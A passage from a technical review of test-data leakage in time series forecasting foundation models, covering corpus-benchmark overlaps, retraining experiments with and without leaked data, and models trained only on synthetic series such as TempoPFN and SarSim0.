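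The Alabama plants in the benchmark are part of the national data in the Chronos corpus, and averaging or sampling the corpus's five-minute readings gives the benchmark's ten-minute ones. Someone comparing dataset lists could miss this overlap, because one list shows national data and the other Alabama data, with only the hourly interval in common. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the connection and left the dataset out as a precaution, though TiRex's developers noted that it was hard to confirm that the copies were identical. Sundial's developers state that they removed all overlaps with GIFT-Eval, but they do not list what they removed, so readers cannot tell whether they removed this one.

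A large source can also contain a benchmark dataset that is not listed by name. Li and colleagues test models on Wike2000, a dataset of daily views of 2,000 Wikipedia pages over 792 days, taken from a 2019 paper. Google Research trained the first TimesFM on page views for all Wikimedia pages from January 2012 to November 2023, except series with too many zeros. The TimesFM corpus therefore probably contains much of Wike2000, though a list of its datasets would not include that name. TimesFM had the lowest error on Wike2000 of the models Li and colleagues tested, at every forecast length.

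Secondhand descriptions of a training corpus can introduce errors. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of TimesFM 3.0 with classical forecasting methods, lists the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection as part of the model's corpus but does not mention that Google removed the parts that overlap with fev-bench. An auditor who relied on this summary would report leakage that, according to Google's model card, did not occur.

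### Searching text and searching numbers

Meyer and colleagues conclude that auditors must always compare the data itself. Researchers can do this for a language model if its training text is public, as with Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, or The Pile, a large text corpus. A search program cuts each benchmark question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks for each run in the corpus. Two writers rarely produce the same 13 words by chance, so a match usually means that the corpus contains the question or that both quote the same passage. The search would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

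Searching for matching text works because copying leaves words unchanged, but numbers often change when a dataset is copied. Suppose a power grid's load over four hours is 6,120, 6,340, 6,510 and 6,480 megawatts. In a copy divided by 1,000, the values are 6.12, 6.34, 6.51 and 6.48, and a search for the original digits finds nothing. Subtracting the mean from each series and dividing by its standard deviation fixes this by making the two versions identical apart from rounding.

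Resampling is harder to undo. Averaging the same four readings over two-hour intervals gives 6,230 and 6,495, and rescaling cannot recover the original four values. The program must instead resample the corpus series, trying every plausible interval and starting point and allowing for averages, sums and samples of every second reading. Exact matching is harder still when one archive left gaps empty and another filled them in, or when TSMixup has combined series into weighted mixtures.

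A program could look for high correlation instead of equality, since correlation does not change when someone rescales a series. But it would also find series that are only similar, such as those from two rain gauges in the same storm. These matches might be useful in a search for indirect leakage, but they would not show that one series was copied from the other.

Short runs of numbers also match by chance far more often than runs of words. In Yang and colleagues' rain data, 73% of days are dry, so 13 consecutive days would all be dry about 1.7% of the time even if each day's weather were independent of the last. Dry days tend to cluster, which makes such runs more common. Solar output recorded every ten minutes contains dozens of consecutive zeros each night. A search therefore needs long stretches with enough variation to be distinctive. Yang and colleagues matched rain gauges value by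 value in this way, but only for one kind of data and one open corpus.

The size of a dataset is a simpler clue, and rescaling the values doesn't change it. Google Research lists 862 hourly Traffic series in the TimesFM training data, with 15,122,928 points in total, or exactly 17,544 each. The Traffic dataset in *TSFM-Bench* has the same number of variables and time steps. The Electricity datasets also match, at 321 series of 26,304 steps. Google lists 42 Weather series, twice as many as the benchmark, but each has the same 52,696 steps. These are the full lengths, so Google seems not to have held back the final 20% of each dataset, which Li and colleagues use for testing.

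Neither kind of search fully covers language models used for forecasting, such as LLMTime, because they read series as text. Google Research pointed out that GPT-3, LLMTime's underlying model, may have been trained on some well-known test series because many blog posts use them as examples. A word-based search could find those digits if the training text were open, but a list of time series datasets would not include the blog posts.

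### Overlap in published comparisons

Meyer and colleagues used their table to check several studies that compare models. Saravanan, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) had tested foundation models on the Electricity dataset, which was in the training data of every one of those models. This may not have changed the ranking among the foundation models much, since all of them had trained on the dataset, but it could have made the whole group look better than conventional methods.

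Montet, Pasquier and Wolf (2025) used a Spanish energy dataset that was also in the training data of the foundation models they tested. Chronos had an error of 4.854 on a percentage-based measure, 40% below the 8.102 of TiDE, the best of the other models. Training on the test data may have contributed to this gap, but Chronos might have had the lower error anyway.

The third study is FoundTS, an early version of *TSFM-Bench* with 14 datasets. Meyer and colleagues report that TimesFM, UniTS and TTM had trained on three of these, and that this led to a "47% - 184% lower" mean squared error than the best models without such training. The 184% figure cannot be correct as stated, because an error more than 100% lower would be negative.

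Meyer and colleagues do not show the calculation or name the datasets, but the results Li and colleagues published for 96-step forecasts suggest how it was done. On Solar, TTM's error was 0.193 and that of Timer, another foundation model, was 0.549. Timer's error is therefore 184% higher than TTM's, although TTM's is only 65% lower than Timer's. Two comparisons between TimesFM and UniTS could match the 47% figure. Meyer and colleagues also report that the best model's advantage on datasets without leakage ranges from 0.3% to 14%, and the two ends of that range match results on two more datasets.

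| Dataset, 96 steps ahead | Lower error | Higher error | Increase from lower to higher | Reduction from higher to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | TTM, 0.193 | Timer, 0.549 | 184% | 65% |
| Traffic | TimesFM, 0.327 | UniTS, 0.481 | 47% | 32% |
| Electricity | TimesFM, 0.119 | UniTS, 0.175 | 47% | 32% |
| Weather | TimesFM, 0.123 | TTM, 0.152 | 24% | 19% |
| ETTm1 | TimesFM, 0.363 | TTM, 0.415 | 14% | 13% |
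| ETTh2 | Moirai, 0.285 | TTM, 0.286 | 0.35% | 0.35% |

Meyer and colleagues most likely divided the difference by the smaller error instead of the larger one. If so, the claim should say that the error was about 32% to 65% lower. It is not entirely clear which models they compared. UniTS is one of the three models they describe as trained on leaked datasets, so it is an odd choice for a rival without leakage. On Solar, TimesFM and a model called ROSE both had lower errors than Timer.

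The Weather dataset fits neither of their ranges. Google's list of training data includes it, so it should count as leaked for TimesFM, but they measured an advantage of only 24% on it. Including Weather would widen the range for leaked datasets and bring it closer to the 14% they found elsewhere.

Even the corrected percentages do not measure the effect of leakage, because they compare different models. On Solar, for example, TTM had the lowest error of the six models at 96 and 192 steps but the highest at 336 and 720, where its error rose above 1.2. If the solar records were in its corpus, they were there for all four forecast lengths. Li and colleagues link such swings to TTM's inability to produce forecasts of arbitrary length. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, which averages the four lengths, TTM came fifth of seven on Solar. Measuring how much a model gained from an overlap requires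 training the same model with and without the overlapping data, as Salesforce did with Moirai.

In *TSFM-Bench*, Li and colleagues tested TimesFM on Electricity, Traffic and Weather and reported the results as zero-shot, although the model had been trained on all three. The mistake was avoidable, because Google Research had published the list of training datasets and had declined to test TimesFM on these three because of the overlap. Li and colleagues had made a table of the domains in each model's training data, such as energy or traffic, but this cannot show which datasets a model was trained on. The 2025 version still lists TimesFM with the lowest zero-shot error on all three.

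Google's own evaluation may contain a similar mistake. Google Research tested TimesFM on 18 Monash datasets and reported that it was the top model "even though we never trained on these datasets". Meyer and colleagues noticed that the training list includes the hourly Traffic dataset, which also seems to be among the 18, and they call this a potential overlap. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) describes a later model, made by training TimesFM further. The paper also lists hourly Traffic as training data and reports results on Monash, so its evaluation may have the same overlap.

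One leaked dataset out of 18 would have little effect on the overall result. Google Research combined the errors with a geometric mean, so a 20% lower error on Traffic would reduce the overall error by 1.2%, and halving the Traffic error would reduce it by 3.8%. Reductions of this size could affect which model ranked first, because the lead over N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, was within the margin of error, but they could not explain the lead of more than 25% over LLMTime.

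### How leaderboards use this information

The audit covers a fixed set of papers, but leaderboards need leakage information for each new model. Developers report whether their model has test-data leakage, and GIFT-Eval shows their answer as a yes or no beside the score but does not adjust the score. A model trained on one small test dataset gets the same flag as one trained on all 23, so readers have to decide how much to discount the result. In September 2026, none of the top ten models, led by TimesFM-3.0, had this flag.

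Shchur and colleagues handle overlap task by task on fev-bench. The leaderboard gives the percentage of tasks for which a model's developers report training on the dataset. On those tasks, it replaces the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, a fast version of Amazon's Chronos. This keeps scores affected by reported overlap out of the ranking while still counting the model's own results on the other tasks.

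The replacement score from Chronos-Bolt is a rough estimate of how the model would have done without the leak. It penalizes models that are usually better than Chronos-Bolt and helps weaker ones. Suppose a model reports overlap on 20 of 100 tasks, and its error on each of those 20 would have been 10% below Chronos-Bolt's without leakage. If the tasks count equally in a geometric mean, the replacement raises the model's overall error by about 2%, close to the gap between first and second place on GIFT-Eval. Developers of strong models therefore have a good reason to remove overlapping data before training, as Google did for TimesFM 3.0, but also a reason not to search thoroughly for overlaps under other names.

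Whether datasets overlap also depends on the leaderboard's rules. Under fev-bench's rule on sampling frequencies, the hourly solar records in the Chronos corpus would overlap with GIFT-Eval's hourly solar test but not with its daily or weekly one, although anyone can calculate the daily and weekly values from the hourly ones. Neither leaderboard's declaration covers correlated series from the same period, such as the stock indices Meyer and colleagues used to test indirect leakage.

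A "no" on GIFT-Eval or a zero on fev-bench can therefore mean that a developer searched the corpus thoroughly, compared a few names or did not recognise a renamed copy. Outsiders can catch some of these errors in open corpora, as TiRex's and Toto's developers did with the solar records, but not in Datadog's telemetry or Salesforce's private series. TimeGPT is not among the 22 models in the audit, and without dataset names, Meyer and colleagues could not have given it a meaningful entry.

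Benchmark designers face the same limit when they choose test data. *TempusBench*, a 2025 evaluation framework, criticises older benchmarks for using poorly documented datasets that overlap with training corpora. According to Meyer and colleagues, *TempusBench* has 48 tasks from sources absent from every known pretraining corpus. To check a confidential corpus, its designers would have to ask the company that owns it.

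## Experiments that train models with and without the overlap

Training the same network with and without the test data measures the effect of an overlap only if the two runs match in every other respect, because more data, more varied data or a different random start can also change the error. None of the time series experiments below matches its runs perfectly, so the overlap may not account for all of the difference in error between them.

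### Moirai with and without the leaked datasets

The original Moirai's training corpus, LOTSA, includes several datasets that GIFT-Eval later used for testing. Aksu and colleagues removed those datasets, retrained Moirai in three sizes on the rest, and tested the old and new models on the nine pairs of dataset and sampling frequency that the leak affected. Seven of the nine are transport data: Seattle road traffic, a second traffic dataset (M_DENSE), and taxi data (SZ_TAXI). The other two are restaurant visits and shop sales.

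Their results table contains a copying error. For all six models, the medium- and long-range figures for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to the short- and medium-range figures for hourly M_DENSE. The M_DENSE figures agree with the benchmark's main results, so the Seattle ones are presumably wrong. Excluding them leaves three datasets with results at all three forecast lengths: Seattle traffic every five minutes, M_DENSE every hour and SZ_TAXI every 15 minutes. Medium and long forecasts are ten and fifteen times as long as short ones, respectively.

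This table gives the change in CRPS from the clean model to the leaking one, as a geometric mean over the three datasets. Negative numbers mean the leaking model had lower error.

| Forecast length | Small | Base | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +4% | −7% | −16% | −7% |
| Medium | 0% | −28% | −38% | −24% |
| Long | −5% | −17% | −34% | −20% |
| All lengths | −1% | −18% | −30% | −17% |

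The base model's 28% depends on another doubtful entry. The version trained with leakage has a CRPS of 0.33 on taxis, where the other five models score 0.46 or 0.47. If that entry were 0.46, the figure would be 20%. Aksu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of leakage grows with forecast length, but on these three datasets it grows from short to medium forecasts and then levels off.

The five-minute Seattle data are the most persuasive. At medium length, the clean models' CRPS was between 0.61 and 0.65 of the seasonal naive forecast's at every model size. The leaking models scored 0.57, 0.37 and 0.31, from small to large. Larger models did better only if they had trained on the Seattle data, which is what one would expect from memorisation. Unfamiliarity with the domain can't explain the difference, because the clean corpus still held seven other collections of five-minute road traffic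 data, one with over four billion observations.

The M_DENSE results are harder to interpret. At medium length, the large model's CRPS fell 49% with the leak, from 0.45 to 0.23. But 0.45 is an odd score for the large clean model, since the small and base ones scored 0.33 and 0.30. If it had matched the base model, the drop would have been 23%. Part of the apparent rule that larger models gain more from leakage therefore comes from one large model that did badly without it.

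On the six pairs with usable results only at short length, the leaking models were about 1% worse on average, and the leaking base model was 30% worse on daily M_DENSE. A leak is unlikely to increase error, so the 30% gap gives some idea of how far two training runs can differ on a single test case for other reasons.

Meyer and colleagues report larger numbers for the larger models in the same experiment. They say the leaking models' mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was lower by 8 points at short range, 15 at medium and 29 at long. They copied only four of the nine pairs, including the duplicated Seattle figures. Restoring the other five pairs and dropping the duplicates gives 3, 17 and 30 points. Their averages by model size, from small to large, are 4, 13 and 34 points, which the same corrections change to 4, 8 and 21. They call these percentage points of MAPE, but the figures in the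 table are ratios to the seasonal naive forecast's error, so a point is one hundredth of that error.

MAPE is also a poor choice for this data. It divides each error by the actual value, so a few values near zero can dominate the average. On long taxi forecasts, Moirai's MAPE is more than twice that of the naive forecast, but its CRPS is about 60% lower. One comparison, the large model's long forecasts for M_DENSE, accounts for 44% of the corrected long-range average.

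The clean and leaking corpora also differ in more than the test data. Aksu and colleagues removed the shared datasets entirely, not just the last 10% that GIFT-Eval uses for testing, so only the leaking models trained on the earlier 90% of those series. If a road sensor in Seattle has its own regular daily pattern, a model could learn it from the earlier part alone. A third Moirai model, trained on the first 90% but not the last 10%, would show how much of the gain came from training on the test data.

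GIFT-Eval's whole evaluation collection, only part of which leaked, has 177 million data points, less than 0.1% of the number in the pretraining corpus. Although the nine pairs account for only 17 of the benchmark's 97 cases, they could noticeably change the overall score. Usable figures exist for 15 of those cases. Under the leaderboard's geometric mean, the differences on those 15 would lower the large model's total CRPS by 3.2% and the base model's by 1.8%, and leave the small model's unchanged. In the current top ten, 3.2% is more than the gap between first and second place.

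### A leak inside mixed series

In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM wanted to see how much of the recent progress in forecasting comes from data and training methods instead of new architectures. They trained a plain transformer, PatchTST-FM, on public and synthetic data. Their training runs were more closely matched, with two models that differ only in one part of the corpus.

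Both models trained on GIFT-Eval Pretrain and ten million KernelSynth series, but they differed in their TSMixup series, which are weighted averages of recorded data. The clean model had four million, from which Wen and colleagues had removed every overlap with GIFT-Eval. The exposed model had ten million, some built from datasets that appear in 23 of the 97 test cases. Both models trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 2,048 windows, with the same settings.

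They tested both models on GIFT-Eval and also on TIME, whose 98 cases were in neither corpus.

| Benchmark | Metric | Clean model | Exposed model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, 97 cases | MASE | 0.712 | 0.696 | −2.2% |
| GIFT-Eval, 97 cases | CRPS | 0.483 | 0.480 | −0.6% |
| TIME, 98 cases | MASE | 0.669 | 0.660 | −1.4% |
| TIME, 98 cases | CRPS | 0.556 | 0.549 | −1.2% |

When Wen and colleagues excluded the 23 leaked cases, the gap between the models narrowed on the remaining 74, and the clean model was slightly ahead on CRPS. The exposed model's advantage on GIFT-Eval was therefore concentrated in the leaked cases. If those cases accounted for all of it, the exposed model's error on them was lower than the clean model's by an average of about 9% in MASE and 2.6% in CRPS. The actual CRPS gain must have been a little higher than 2.6%, because the clean model was slightly better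 on the other cases.

That is still far below the figure for Moirai, whose large version had a 19% lower CRPS with the leak over its 15 usable cases. One reason may be that most TSMixup series blend a leaked recording with others, whereas LOTSA contained the recordings themselves. Another possible reason is that PatchTST-FM trained very little on the leaked series. Its data loader picks a dataset, with equal probability for all but very small ones, and then a series within it. If TSMixup counts as one of about a hundred datasets, it supplied about two million of the 205 million training windows. Since TSMixup has ten million series, most of them would never have been used.

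The TIME results are evidence against memorisation. The exposed model also did better on TIME, although it had trained on none of the test data, and its lead in CRPS was twice as large as on GIFT-Eval. Wen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse corpus improves generalisation to unseen datasets. Removing the overlap had also removed useful training material.

Removing leaked data can also remove useful training data, which may explain Wen and colleagues' results on Australian solar power, one of the TIME datasets. The exposed model's MASE was 8% lower than the clean model's on short forecasts, 11% lower on medium ones and 15% lower on long ones. Wen and colleagues do not list the datasets behind the leak, but a developer who cleans TSMixup for GIFT-Eval would have to remove the Chronos collection's American solar records, because they overlap with GIFT-Eval's Alabama data. If they did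 so, the clean model lost some of its general training data on solar power as well as the leaked Alabama test data. On the other two TIME datasets for which Wen and colleagues publish individual scores, neither model was consistently better.

The experiment only partly separates the effect of exposure to test data from the effect of a richer corpus. The exposed corpus contained test data, but it also had more mixtures from more sources, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Any benefit of a richer corpus should appear without leakage in both the 74 clean cases and the 98 from TIME, but CRPS improved in only one of the two sets. It would help to train a third model on ten million mixtures of equally varied data that includes none of the GIFT-Eval datasets. It would also help to add copies of test series to a corpus in known amounts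 while keeping the rest of the data the same.

To estimate how much the TIME result depends on the choice of test datasets, Wen and colleagues resampled them 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the ratio of the exposed model's error to the clean model's was 0.975 to 0.995 for MASE and 0.977 to 0.997 for CRPS, so both intervals exclude 1. However, each model was trained only once, and the intervals don't account for how much the result might vary between training runs.

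Their paper includes a second run of the clean recipe, made later on different hardware to compare input sizes. It scored 0.719 in MASE and 0.487 in CRPS on GIFT-Eval, 1.0% and 0.8% worse than the first run. The leak's apparent effect on CRPS, 0.6%, is smaller than the difference between the two clean runs, and the gains on TIME are only slightly larger than that difference. There are no such intervals for the comparison on GIFT-Eval because the exposed model's scores on individual cases are not available.

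Other choices affected accuracy more than the leak did. Adding KernelSynth and clean TSMixup data to the recorded series lowered MASE by 10% and CRPS by 11%. Quadrupling the length of history the model could take as input lowered MASE by 3.5% and CRPS by 4%. For a model like this one, where the leaked data was sparse and diluted by other data, a good score on GIFT-Eval would have mostly reflected forecasting ability rather than the leak.

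### An earlier experiment with images

Image researchers faced the same question about CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP does well on test sets designed to challenge models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This may be because CLIP's training collection is so large that it contains many pictures very like the ones in the tests.

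*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests that explanation by removing the training images that resemble the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do, then retraining CLIP on the rest. The retrained models lost no significant accuracy and remained far better on the unusual images than ImageNet models of comparable performance. Close resemblance to the test images therefore cannot be the main reason for CLIP's success.

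Like the TIME comparison, this result suggests that models trained on a large and varied corpus keep their skills when the nearest matches are removed from it. Neither experiment rules out domain familiarity, because a training set without the drawings closest to a test drawing can still contain thousands of other drawings.

The comparison with forecasting is also limited. An image classifier predicts a category that many other pictures share, so removing a near-copy of a test image takes away little that the model couldn't learn from other images. A forecasting model has to predict a particular sequence of numbers, and the Seattle results suggest that removing the leaked series may take away the only place where the model could have found that sequence.

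### Correlated series from the test period

All these experiments study the effect of including test data, or close copies of it, in the training corpus. Measuring indirect leakage requires a different design, in which both corpora exclude the test series and related series continue into the test period in only one of them.

Suppose that bus and metro ridership in a city rise and fall together, and a network trains on the bus figures for the whole year. It learns that a certain run of values in November leads to a certain run in December. In the test it receives the metro's November figures, which look much the same after rescaling. It continues them as it learned to continue the bus figures, and the forecast is good because the same holidays and strikes affected both.

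Meyer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz had ridership figures for metro, bus, road and train for all of 2024, and they kept the metro figures out of training. They trained one model on the other series up to the start of the metro test period, and another on the same series through the end of that period. The first model's mean absolute error on the metro was 439, and the second's was 248, which is 43% lower.

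Meyer and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to indirect leakage, but the second model was also trained on a part of the year missing from the first model's data. Because the data covered only 2024, a model trained only on the months before the test period had no examples of that season. A foundation model trained on a decade of ridership would have learned the usual December pattern even without data from December 2024. Some of the 43% improvement therefore probably comes from ordinary seasonal patterns. As Meyer and colleagues point out, the setting was also close to ideal for a leak, since nearly all the training data was strongly correlated with the target.

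They designed their own experiment to test whether the effect persists in a more mixed corpus. The target was the American S&P 500 share index in 2020, when the pandemic caused a crash. They trained a small transformer from scratch, since an existing foundation model might already have been trained on data from the crash. Its corpus had 484 series, nearly all of them daily cash withdrawals or monthly tourism figures, plus seven share indices. In the clean version, the indices stopped in December 2019. In the leaking version, they ran through 2020, which put about 1,600 observations from that year into a corpus of nearly 206,000.

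Meyer and colleagues trained ten models with the leak and ten without it, using ten random seeds. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error on the S&P 500 was 190 points with the leak and 217 without it. For the rest of the year, the averages were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. During the crash, the model with the leak did better in eight of the ten pairs, by up to 37%.

Their appendix lists the error for every seed, so the uncertainty can be calculated. Subtracting the leaking model's error from the clean model's for each seed gives ten gains, from −10 to 92 points. Their mean is 26.7 and their standard deviation is 32.0, which gives a standard error of 10.1 and a 95% t-interval from about 4 to 50 points. The leak probably helped, but a gain of 2% fits the data almost as well as one of 23%.

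The averages nearly matched in the later period, but the mean gain of −0.4 points had a standard error of 11.2, so the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss of 25 points. Subtracting each pair's later gain from its gain during the crash is a better test of whether the benefit was specific to the crash. The average difference is 27 points with a standard error of 8.3, which supports the claim that it was.

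Meyer and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for every seed and both corpora, with 50 trials per search. The selected models had from two to eight layers, and their learning rates differed by a factor of almost 90. Each seed therefore gives a comparison between two different networks, not a repetition of the same comparison, and sharing a seed does little to make two models alike. Treating the twenty models as unrelated gives a standard error of 9.3, slightly smaller than the one obtained by pairing them by seed.

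The search also used different data for the two kinds of model. The clean models trained on share prices from January 2015 to June 2019, and Meyer and colleagues chose their settings by the error on the second half of 2019. For the leaking models, they used January 2016 to June 2020 for training and the second half of 2020 for choosing the settings. The leaking models did not train on the last six months of the test year, which may be why they had no advantage there. The test year still leaked into them through both the training data and the choice of settings.

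Two more features of the design make the result hard to generalise. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which follows thirty large American companies and moves almost in step with the S&P 500, so it is closer to a copy of the target than the German DAX is. The clean models also had no stock market crash in their training data, since their prices began in 2015. The leaking models may have learned how markets behave in a crash, which would be domain familiarity, rather than what happened in March 2020. Adding prices from the 2008 financial crisis to the clean models' training data would help to tell the two apart.

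These twenty small models are evidence that a transformer can exploit correlated series that make up less than 1% of its data, but only in one market during one extreme event. Training with more seeds would narrow the interval for that event but would provide no evidence about others. Meyer and colleagues argue that large foundation models are probably more susceptible because they can memorise more and are more likely to have trained on a correlated series. That is plausible, but a correlated series is also a far smaller part of a corpus with hundreds of billions of points. They concede that the size of the effect in real foundation models is largely unknown.

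They did find candidates in existing corpora. The Monash archive has hourly weather for Melbourne from 2010 to May 2021, which covers the test period for its Melbourne pedestrian counts at the end of April 2020. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all use both datasets. Lag-Llama's developers trained it on air quality in twelve Beijing districts from 2013 to 2017 and also used readings from Beijing's airport from 2010 to 2013.

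Sharing a place and period does not make such a pair of datasets a serious leak. Melbourne's lockdown in April 2020 affected the number of people on the streets far more than the weather did, and it does not appear in temperature records. Two air quality monitors in one city are a stronger case for leakage because the same smog reaches both, although these two datasets overlap only in 2013.

### The same series at another frequency

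Developers disagree on whether training on a recording at one frequency spoils a test on the same recording at another. Meyer and colleagues divide the field into two groups. The developers of TimesFM and TiRex and the designers of fev-bench treat the versions as practically independent. The developers of Moirai-MoE, a later version of Moirai, and of FlowState, which has a scaling factor for different sampling rates, treat them as dependent and build their networks to use patterns that recur across frequencies.

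Meyer and colleagues side with the second camp for two reasons. They argue that versions of one recording remain highly correlated when aligned by date, and that a foundation model that captures the overall shape of a series should recognise it at any resolution. The second reason is weaker, because a designer can build a network on the expectation that daily cycles look alike at different sampling rates without believing that the network will recognise a particular week of data.

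The amount of leakage also depends on whether the training data is coarser or finer than the test data. Training on daily data leaks only part of an hourly test, since a daily average shows whether Tuesday was busy but not how busy it was at eight in the morning.

Wen and colleagues sometimes average a recorded series to a coarser frequency during training, for example from hourly to daily, to expose the model to a wider range of seasonal patterns. They keep the original frequency at least half the time. A model trained this way on an hourly recording has also trained on its daily averages, so testing it on those averages is direct leakage, even though fev-bench would not count it as leakage.

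The Moirai experiment provides some evidence about models without this step, though Aksu and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. The transport datasets come from LibCity, a library of urban data, and LOTSA's other LibCity datasets each appear at one frequency, so the leaked copies were probably the five-minute Seattle data and the hourly M_DENSE data. On short forecasts at those frequencies, the leaking models' CRPS was about 10% lower than the clean models'. At coarser frequencies, it was 3% lower on hourly Seattle traffic, 1% higher on daily Seattle traffic and 13% higher on daily M_DENSE.

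Each of these figures averages only three pairs of models, and the experiment has no usable results for longer forecasts at the coarser frequencies. These limited results favour the first camp, because training on the five-minute data helped Moirai forecast that data but apparently did not help it forecast the same traffic in daily form. An auditor should still record the overlap, because a model trained differently could benefit from it.

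## Training only on synthetic or private data

Some researchers keep public recordings out of the corpus so that they don't have to search it for overlaps. If a program generates every training series, or every series comes from one company's private records, the corpus cannot contain a public benchmark's test data, even under another name.

A model trained only on synthetic data can serve as a control, because its score shows how accurate a network can be without exposure to the test data. If a model trained on public archives does no better, its score can be reached without such exposure. If it does better, the comparison is less informative, because the cause may be leakage or may be that recorded data is better training material.

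### How TempoPFN generates series

This approach goes back to ForecastPFN, a 2023 model trained only on synthetic series. PFN stands for "prior-data fitted network". The designer writes a program that generates random series from a broad set of assumptions, called a prior, and the network learns to forecast them. ForecastPFN's program generates each series by multiplying a trend, several seasonal cycles and random noise. Given the history of a real series, the network continues it as it learned to continue similar synthetic ones.

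Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, widened the prior considerably. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. One of about ten generators produces a base series.
2. A second program may blend it with other series, reverse it in time, flip its sign, add weekend dips or sudden breaks, or clip its extreme values.
3. During training, the series is cut at a random point into a history and a future, and the network predicts the future from the history.

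The blending uses TSMixup, with only synthetic ingredients.

The most important generator uses a stochastic differential equation, a model of how a quantity drifts and fluctuates over time. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the value *y* changes by *θ*(*μ* − *y*)Δ*t* + *σ*√Δ*t* · *Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The first term pulls the series towards its mean *μ*, and the second adds noise. If *y* is 10, *μ* is 4, *θ* is 2 and the step is 0.01, the pull is −0.12. If *σ* is 0.3, the noise typically has a size of about 0.03. The program switches at random between a calm regime with a strong pull and a noisy one with a weak pull, and it can add trends and cycles to both the mean and the noise.

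Several other generators draw curves from Gaussian processes, as KernelSynth does. One of them, CauKer, links the curves in a random network of causes and effects, so that some series are distorted combinations of others. The audio generators use a sound synthesis library. To imitate network traffic, for example, they combine a slow oscillation for the base load, bursts of noise for data packets, dips for congestion and sharp spikes for attacks.

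Moroshan and colleagues removed one generator at a time and retrained the model, using a shorter training run. Removing the differential-equation generator raised the CRPS on GIFT-Eval by 26%, from 0.577 to 0.729. Replacing the network with a small version of Chronos-2, trained on the same series, changed the CRPS by less than 1%. The synthetic data therefore seems to matter much more than the choice between these two networks.

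### How SarSim0 generates series

In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) built a simpler simulator, SarSim0, from a classical forecasting model called SARIMA. In SARIMA, each value is a weighted sum of values and random shocks from recent time steps and earlier seasons.

Choosing the weights at random often produces series that explode. The rule *y*ₜ = 1.4*y*ₜ₋₁ − 0.45*y*ₜ₋₂ + shock is stable, but changing −0.45 to −0.35 makes the series grow by about 7% per step, or more than a thousandfold in 100 steps. Whether a shock fades or grows, and how quickly, depends on numbers called the rule's poles. A series is stable if all its poles are smaller than 1 in size. The first rule has poles at 0.9 and 0.5, while the second has one at 1.07.

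SarSim0 works as follows:

1. It draws the poles at random within the stable range, calculates the weights from them and runs the rule forward from random starting values. Running totals then add trends and lasting seasonal cycles.
2. It combines a fast series with a slow one, such as a daily cycle in hourly data with a weekly one. It either adds them or lets the slow series scale the swings of the fast one.
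3. It adds noise that depends on the level of the series, in the form of random counts, bursts or occasional very large shocks. Some series get no noise.

The simulator is fast enough to make new series during training, so a network can train on about a billion of them without seeing any twice.

### Scores beside models trained on recorded data

The table compares GIFT-Eval scores for synthetic-only models and models trained on recordings. Both measures are relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

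| Model | Recorded series in the corpus | CRPS | MASE | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempoPFN | None | 0.533 | 0.788 | Moroshan and colleagues |
| TabPFN-TS | None; trained on synthetic tables | 0.544 | 0.771 | Moroshan and colleagues |
| PatchTST with SarSim0 | None | 0.573 | 0.837 | Oreshkin and colleagues |
| Moirai-Large | Yes, with benchmark overlap | 0.599 | 0.874 | Oreshkin and colleagues |
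| Chronos-Base | Yes, with benchmark overlap | 0.647 | 0.870 | Oreshkin and colleagues |
| TimesFM, early version | Yes, with benchmark overlap | 0.680 | 1.077 | Oreshkin and colleagues |
| TimesFM 2.0 | Yes | 0.550 | 0.758 | Moroshan and colleagues |
| PatchTST-FM, clean version | Yes, without benchmark overlap | 0.483 | 0.712 | Wen and colleagues |

The synthetic-only models have a lower CRPS than the early Moirai, Chronos and TimesFM models, all of which had trained on some of the benchmark's datasets. That overlap could only have helped the early models, so a model can match their scores without it.

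Newer models trained on recorded data outperform TempoPFN. The clean PatchTST-FM has a CRPS 9% lower than TempoPFN's, and TimesFM-3.0, the current leader, has one about 15% lower. Direct leakage is unlikely to explain PatchTST-FM's advantage.

On fev-bench, TempoPFN ranks fifth by share of comparisons won but eighth by average error reduction, at 25.7% relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-2 leads with a 35.5% reduction and has no reported overlap between its training data and the benchmark. Part of that gap must come from task design, since many tasks supply covariates and TempoPFN can read only one series at a time.

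Oreshkin and colleagues also trained the same networks on series from two older generators. PatchTST scored a CRPS of 1.060 when trained on ForecastPFN's series, which is worse than the seasonal naive forecast, and 0.702 when trained on KernelSynth's. The second score may understate how well KernelSynth works as training data, because the generator is slow and they could store only ten million of its series. Moroshan and colleagues got 0.715 with their own modified version of ForecastPFN's generator, so implementations under one name can evidently produce very different training data.

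### Mixing synthetic and recorded series

In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) directly measured what recorded data adds. They trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on 16 corpora, each with one million stretches of 1,024 steps. Eleven corpora each came from a different synthetic generator, one mixed the output of all eleven generators equally, one contained only recordings, and three combined recordings with the synthetic mixture. The recordings came from GIFT-Eval Pretrain.

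KernelSynth was the best single generator for both Moirai and Chronos, but the ranking of the others depended on the network. ETS, which simulates exponential smoothing models, was second best for Moirai by CRPS and worst for Chronos. The equal mixture matched KernelSynth for Moirai. For Chronos, its CRPS was 0.906, compared with 0.936 for KernelSynth, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

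The next table gives the average CRPS over three training runs for each share of recordings.

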